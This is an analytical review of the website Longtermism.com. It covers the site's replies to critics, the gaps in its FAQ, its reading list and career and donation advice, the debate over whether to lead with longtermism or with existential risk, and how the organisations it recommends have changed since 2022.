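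Moorhouse accepts that quotations "reproduced outside of their wider context" could make people worry, which is probably a reference to Torres. He replies that longtermists count permanent totalitarianism as an existential catastrophe, so they have special reason to oppose it. He also argues that past totalitarian regimes were wrong about the facts, because their violence did not make the world better even in the long run. He finds it very hard to imagine a realistic case where longtermists would favour mass repression and other reasonable people would not.

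Häggström's example is contrived, but it is a case of that kind, and leaders do act on poor evidence about remote threats. The point about past regimes doesn't help much either, since their leaders were also sure they had the facts right. A better reply, which Moorhouse doesn't give, would be that a goal's importance doesn't make every means of pursuing it permissible. For example, you can think curing cancer is a key moral priority without supporting experiments on prisoners.

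Balwit comes closer to an answer in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*. She points to longtermists' own writing on fanaticism, their warnings against doing harm for good ends, and their habit of looking for actions that seem right on several moral views. She adds that many longtermists are vegetarians who give to charity, but this doesn't guarantee that a future politician who borrows their arguments will act well. She also notes that Häggström supports longtermism and resents Torres's use of his example.

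Her other complaint is that Torres quotes selectively. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", but leaves out that he was describing what follows for "standard utilitarians". Torres also quotes Bostrom calling the collapse of civilisation a "small misstep for mankind", but omits the next sentence, which suggests treating both collapse and extinction as "unimaginably bad".

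Torres replied in *A Harmful Idea* that the target was the view Bostrom set out, whether or not Bostrom held it, and that the philosopher Peter Singer had read Bostrom the same way. Torres repeated that people who took the view seriously could come to support nuclear first strikes or worldwide surveillance. But the post ends, with a promise to continue, before it reaches Balwit's section on what longtermism can justify.

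Balwit is right about the missing context, but arguments can still be dangerous regardless of intent, as Torres says. Longtermists therefore need firm limits on what people may do for the sake of the future. The FAQ would be stronger if it included the limits Balwit describes.

### What the FAQ leaves out

The most serious omission is population ethics. Here, as in the introduction, Moorhouse never asks whether it is a loss if people don't come to exist. Torres raises the question in *A Harmful Idea* with a thought experiment. Joey hides a nuclear bomb that will kill a million people 1,000 years from now, while Suzy builds a device that will prevent a million births at that time. If only total wellbeing matters, and the lives would have been equally good, their actions are equally bad. Torres finds this absurd, because people who are never born can't suffer or miss anything.

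Balwit asks readers to imagine instead that everyone on Earth becomes sterile. She thinks that, beyond the grief of people who wanted children, it would be sad that nobody was left to listen to music or laugh at a joke. Many people share both intuitions, and it is hard to find a theory that fits both. If failing to create a happy person is no loss, for instance, it takes some work to explain why creating a miserable one is wrong.

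If Torres is right, extinction would still be a disaster for the people it killed, but the trillions who would never be born would no longer count as a reason to prevent it. Longtermists could still try to prevent a permanent tyranny, because people would exist to suffer under it. Even then, almost any big policy changes who meets whom, and so who is born, which makes it hard to say that a bad policy harmed people who would not have existed without it.

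Moorhouse also leaves out discounting, which he had argued against in his 2021 essay. Even if a delay alone doesn't make a harm matter less, you might still discount because the people you hope to help may never exist. A constant extinction risk of 1 in 6 per century works like a discount rate of about 0.18% a year, and it leaves humanity about one chance in 80 million of surviving for 10,000 years. Anyone who expects the risk to stay high can therefore agree with Moorhouse that people matter equally whenever they live, and still give little weight to the far future.

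The last omission is cluelessness, the worry that we can't tell whether our actions will do more good or harm in the long run. The FAQ's first answer deals with a few effects that people can foresee, but every action has many others. Thorstad mentions research into deflecting asteroids. It could make humanity safer, but Ord and others think it could be a bad idea because people might also use the technology to steer asteroids towards the Earth. Longtermists also disagree about whether some AI safety work speeds up the development of dangerous systems. Even *Remarks about longtermism*, a sympathetic reply to Torres by an employee of the Future of Humanity Institute, concedes that longtermism's practical advice "can be very unclear".

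The technical papers on the site's reading list include Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Tarsney models how an action's effects become harder to predict over time, as later events wipe them out. He finds that longtermism holds up well for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions it does so only because of minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Moorhouse, by contrast, says in the FAQ that longtermism doesn't depend on such probabilities.

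## The site as a way into effective altruism

The site's pages run from the introduction to the reading list to the "get involved" page, whose last link leads to an explanation of effective altruism. Before that link, Moorhouse recommends about ten organisations and funds, nearly all of them part of the effective altruism movement or close to it.

### The reading list

Moorhouse puts Ord's *The Precipice* first and calls it "a good place to start". MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* comes next, followed by *The Long View*, a free collection of essays on policy and philanthropy. Further down, he recommends Karnofsky's "most important century" series to readers with time for only one thing. The series argues that advanced AI could speed up science enough to make this century the most important in human history.

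This choice is surprising because the introduction treats AI as one danger among several. Someone who takes the advice and reads only Karnofsky will think that longtermism is largely about AI. That is probably closer to what many longtermists believe, but nothing on the home page prepares readers for that emphasis.

The list has no book devoted to AI alignment, although Russell's *Human Compatible* and Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, both good books for general readers, were out by 2020. Russell is the expert Moorhouse names in the introduction, so his book would have been an easy addition.

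The list also includes little criticism. Tarsney's paper examines one major objection, Moorhouse's own essay discusses several, and the list links to Wikipedia's article on longtermism partly for its section on criticism, but no entry sets out to argue that longtermism is wrong. A beginners' list could reasonably skip Torres's hostile essays, but milder critiques were available. Denise Melchin posted *Why I am probably not a longtermist* on the EA Forum in September 2021, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Against Longtermism* was out by January 2022, months before Moorhouse updated the list.

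The selection is broader in other respects. It includes the economist Tyler Cowen's *Stubborn Attachments*, which concludes from similar premises that people should focus on sustainable economic growth, and a history of everything since the Big Bang. A fold-out section covers "long-term thinking", a looser tradition that Moorhouse calls a close relative of longtermism.

### Careers, research and donations

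On the "get involved" page, Moorhouse first refers people who are choosing or changing careers to 80,000 Hours for its free advice, podcast and job board. Anyone with a project in mind, such as research or a new student group, can ask the Long-Term Future Fund for a grant.

Moorhouse argues that good practical projects are rare because the research behind them is rare, and that the field is young enough for newcomers to make conceptual breakthroughs. He suggests reading the research agendas of the Legal Priorities Project, Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and especially the Forethought Foundation. Students can get free coaching from Effective Thesis.

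Moorhouse discusses donations last, and says that many longtermist causes need skilled people and ambitious ideas more than money. He suggests two funds. Specialists at Longview Philanthropy choose the grants for the Longtermism Fund, while the Long-Term Future Fund more often backs newer and more speculative projects. He adds that small donors sometimes have an advantage, because some organisations can't accept large foundation grants. His example is Guarding Against Pandemics, which lobbied for biosecurity in the United States. Major philanthropists can ask Longview for an individual giving plan, and anyone can join Giving What We Can, whose members commit to giving throughout their lives.

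All this is specific enough for a reader to act on the same day. It is less useful to someone who can't change jobs or spare much money, and it doesn't direct readers to local groups or events where they could meet others interested in these ideas.

### Whether readers have to join a movement

In the FAQ, Moorhouse says that people in effective altruism developed much of longtermism but can't claim "close to full credit" for it. You can accept longtermism without accepting effective altruism, or the reverse. He compares longtermism to human rights or sustainable development, which plenty of researchers and officials care about without thinking of themselves as one community. He also says that many staff at important longtermist organisations don't identify much with effective altruism, though he gives no figures.

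The "get involved" page lists almost nothing for a reader who likes longtermism but not effective altruism. Moorhouse could have added Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, or the Long Now Foundation, whose co-founder Stewart Brand has a book on the reading list.

One explanation is that effective altruists were doing most of the work on improving the long-term future. In 2021, a person who wanted a job or grant specifically for that work would probably have ended up at one of these organisations anyway. Moorhouse names the movement openly, describes how it relates to longtermism and links to it last.

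The less friendly explanation is that longtermism is disguised recruitment. Torres argued in Salon (2022) that many people would object to the ideas behind longtermism, so its promoters faced a marketing question about which definition of the word would give them the most influence. MacAskill described the choice in similar terms when he commented on Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He said he preferred to promote longtermism over strong longtermism partly because the weaker claim "gets almost all the value", since the two usually recommend the same actions. But he also said he was much more confident that the weaker claim was true, and it isn't dishonest to argue for the claim you are most sure of.

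The "get involved" page is obviously meant to recruit people, and Moorhouse is open about what for, but he doesn't say how closely the organisations it recommends are connected. MacAskill advised him on the site, wrote one of the three books at the top of the reading list, and co-founded both 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. A newcomer could easily take these for independent recommendations, a mistake that one sentence about the overlap would have prevented.

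### Who uses the site

Nobody seems to have published figures for the site's traffic, or for how many visitors later changed careers, donated or joined a group. Most of the evidence that people use the site comes from links to it.

The EA Forum's entry on longtermism lists the site as its only external link and cites Moorhouse's 2021 essay for the three-part argument. Wikipedia's article on longtermism lists the essay as further reading and the site as an external link. It also cites two answers from the FAQ, one for the figure on how little the world spends on longtermist causes and the other for Moorhouse's view that, for most of history, people had no clear way to improve the distant future. Moorhouse in turn recommends the Wikipedia article.

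These links probably bring in some curious readers, but no course syllabus, local group or academic paper has been found to use the site. Uses of the essay aren't evidence that people use the site, even though the two texts overlap heavily.

The 2024 EA Survey gives a rough idea of how much any website could matter. It had 2,078 respondents, though loosely involved people were probably less likely to take part. When asked where they had first heard of effective altruism, 17.9% said from someone they knew, 15.8% from 80,000 Hours and 12.7% from a book, article or blog. In 24% of the 1,196 written answers the researchers coded, the person had come across material made by effective altruists without anyone actively promoting it to them, which is how most people would find Longtermism.com.

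That 24% covers every such website, book and article, so one small site can account for only a tiny part of it. Of the 65 people who named a particular article, only six named the most common one, Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. Moorhouse's site could have introduced several people to the movement without appearing in the results. The 111 people who named a book most often mentioned MacAskill's earlier *Doing Good Better* and two books by Singer, all mainly about doing good in the present. Neither of the first two books on Moorhouse's list was among the four most often mentioned.

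Most people also seem to come to longtermism through effective altruism, whereas Moorhouse starts with the far future and introduces effective altruism at the end. According to earlier analyses of the survey data, about 60% of longtermists had previously prioritized another cause, typically something like global poverty.

The site may do more good by sending readers to other organisations. In the survey, 59.2% of respondents said 80,000 Hours, the first organisation on Moorhouse's page, had been important for getting them involved. The figure is somewhat inflated because 80,000 Hours also advertised the survey, but it is still 53.2% without the people who came that way. Personal contact was important for 60.9% of highly engaged respondents and 26.5% of the others. Some of that gap must arise because engaged people meet more effective altruists, but it still suggests that the page is weaker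 for not listing groups and events.

### Longtermism or existential risk first

In April 2022, while MacAskill was preparing to launch his book, effective altruists began arguing about whether longtermism was a good introduction. Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the popular blog Astral Codex Ten, thought it was not a good one for most audiences. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If that was right, he thought, AI could kill his readers and everyone they knew, so starting with the moral value of people in the year 30,000 seemed a roundabout way to get them worried.

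Alexander accepted that longtermists and people focused on the present could disagree in theory. Suppose you can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or prevent a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for the present generation, and preventing the war is much better only if you also count future generations. But in practice nobody can end poverty for a billion people with certainty, and he thought both groups would nearly always support the same work.

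MacAskill replied that summer that he wanted to promote both ideas and see which caught on, but leaned towards longtermism because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed. He argued that people who learn only about a means can go wrong when circumstances change. Someone who gives up meat for their health, for example, may replace beef with chicken, which is worse for animals because it takes many more chickens to produce the same amount of meat. Likewise, people who worried about AI only for their own sake might lose interest if progress slowed, or decide that its benefits to them were worth the risk. They might also overlook value lock-in, which need not kill anyone. He added that early message tests had found longtermism and existential risk about equally appealing, while many people hated the idea of AI risk.

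Claire Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, mostly sided with Alexander. She had led the Open Philanthropy team that funded the growth of the longtermist community, and she wrote the piece as a private memo in July 2022. She asked her colleagues to imagine waking up with no memory of the movement and learning that AI might soon endanger everyone. She thought few of them would decide that the best way to recruit help was to teach people effective altruism and then the philosophy of the far future. She also felt uneasy about introducing people to a broad movement while hoping they would end up in one part of it.

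Zabel thought it important that a surprisingly large share of people doing useful work on existential risk had come through effective altruism. She knew of relatively few people who had gone into full-time work on AI or biosecurity because of existential risk alone, though this seemed less true by 2023. A commenter, OllieBase, added that settling on one message too early can stop a movement from learning. If effective altruists had decided around 2010 to talk only about good charities, they might have taken much longer to notice AI.

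Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, noted that organisations had already shifted over about six months from talking about "longtermism" to "global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy had renamed Zabel's old team to match. Barnes was mildly against the change. He thought it might bring in more resources but harm clear thinking in the community and longtermist work that isn't about catastrophes.

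*Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (Rethink Priorities, 2024) later provided better evidence on public reactions. It reported three pilot studies, two of which included longtermism. In one, about 2,100 American adults rated various ideas after seeing the name, a description or both. Longtermism did badly in all three versions, and respondents picked it most often as the idea they liked least. In the other, about 1,200 British adults rated it well below AI safety, pandemic preparedness and effective altruism. The researchers estimated that around 70% would choose "effective giving", the next lowest-rated item, over longtermism. Longtermism also came last when people said what they wanted to learn more about, while AI safety was near the top.

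These results undercut MacAskill's claim about which message appeals more, at least for the general public, but they support his warning that such things are hard to guess. On the prediction site Manifold, people betting on six of the comparisons got four wrong, mostly by expecting "effective giving" or "effective altruism" to beat specific risks.

The studies don't show that Moorhouse's home page puts people off. The description they tested, with its "key moral priority of our time" and a future "hundreds or thousands of years away", is closer to the definition in his introduction than to the milder one on the home page. A similarly mild message, about the children of our grandchildren's generation, had done well in the earlier tests that MacAskill cited. Average ratings also reveal little about the few people who might devote a career to the subject.

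*Talking about longtermism isn't very important* (2025) argues that the work usually doesn't need longtermism to justify it, since the danger to people alive now is reason enough. Commenters disagreed about how much it would cost to save a life this way. One supposed that a $26 billion programme, about the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money, would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That would save 80 million of today's eight billion people in expectation, at $325 each, far less than any malaria-net charity spends to save a life. Another commenter's optimistic estimate was about $9,000 per life, roughly twice the cost of saving someone from malaria. At that cost, the case for choosing this work over malaria prevention would depend on concern for future people.

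Nobody can measure how much a given project reduces the risk, so neither number is very reliable. Still, a beginner can take preventing extinction seriously without knowing that it is the cheapest way to save lives. The risk to people alive today would make a better opening for most newcomers, and longtermism could follow as a further reason to care. MacAskill's worry about lock-in is still a good reason to include longtermism. Moorhouse has the material for this approach in the FAQ, where he says you "often barely need to appeal to future generations", but few visitors will read that far before deciding whether they are interested.

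### The recommended routes since 2022

Several of the organisations on the "get involved" page have closed, changed their names or taken up other work, and Moorhouse has not updated the page.

| Recommendation on the site | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Guarding Against Pandemics | Lost its main backer when FTX collapsed in November 2022 |
| Global Priorities Institute | Closed in 2025 |
| Longtermism Fund | Became the Emerging Challenges Fund |
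| Legal Priorities Project | Became the Institute for Law & AI |
| Forethought Foundation | Gave way to Forethought |
| 80,000 Hours | Turned its main focus to advanced AI in 2025 |

Guarding Against Pandemics has aged worst. Moorhouse had presented it as a place where small donors could make a difference, but it depended heavily on money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose brother Gabe ran it. A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023. He had been one of effective altruism's most prominent supporters, and the scandal damaged the movement's reputation and finances.

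The movement has partly recovered. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again*, engagement with the centre's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025, above the target of 7.5–10%. Newcomers who follow Moorhouse's guide into effective altruism can therefore still find an active community.

They will find a narrower choice of work, though. In 2022 the recommended organisations covered roughly the same range of problems as Moorhouse's introduction. Three of the six in the table now work mainly on AI. The change at 80,000 Hours matters most, because it is the page's main source of career advice. Its older articles on other problems remain online, and staff said in 2025 that they would keep linking to the wider movement. But it offers much less new material on giving future generations a voice in parliament than on working on AI.
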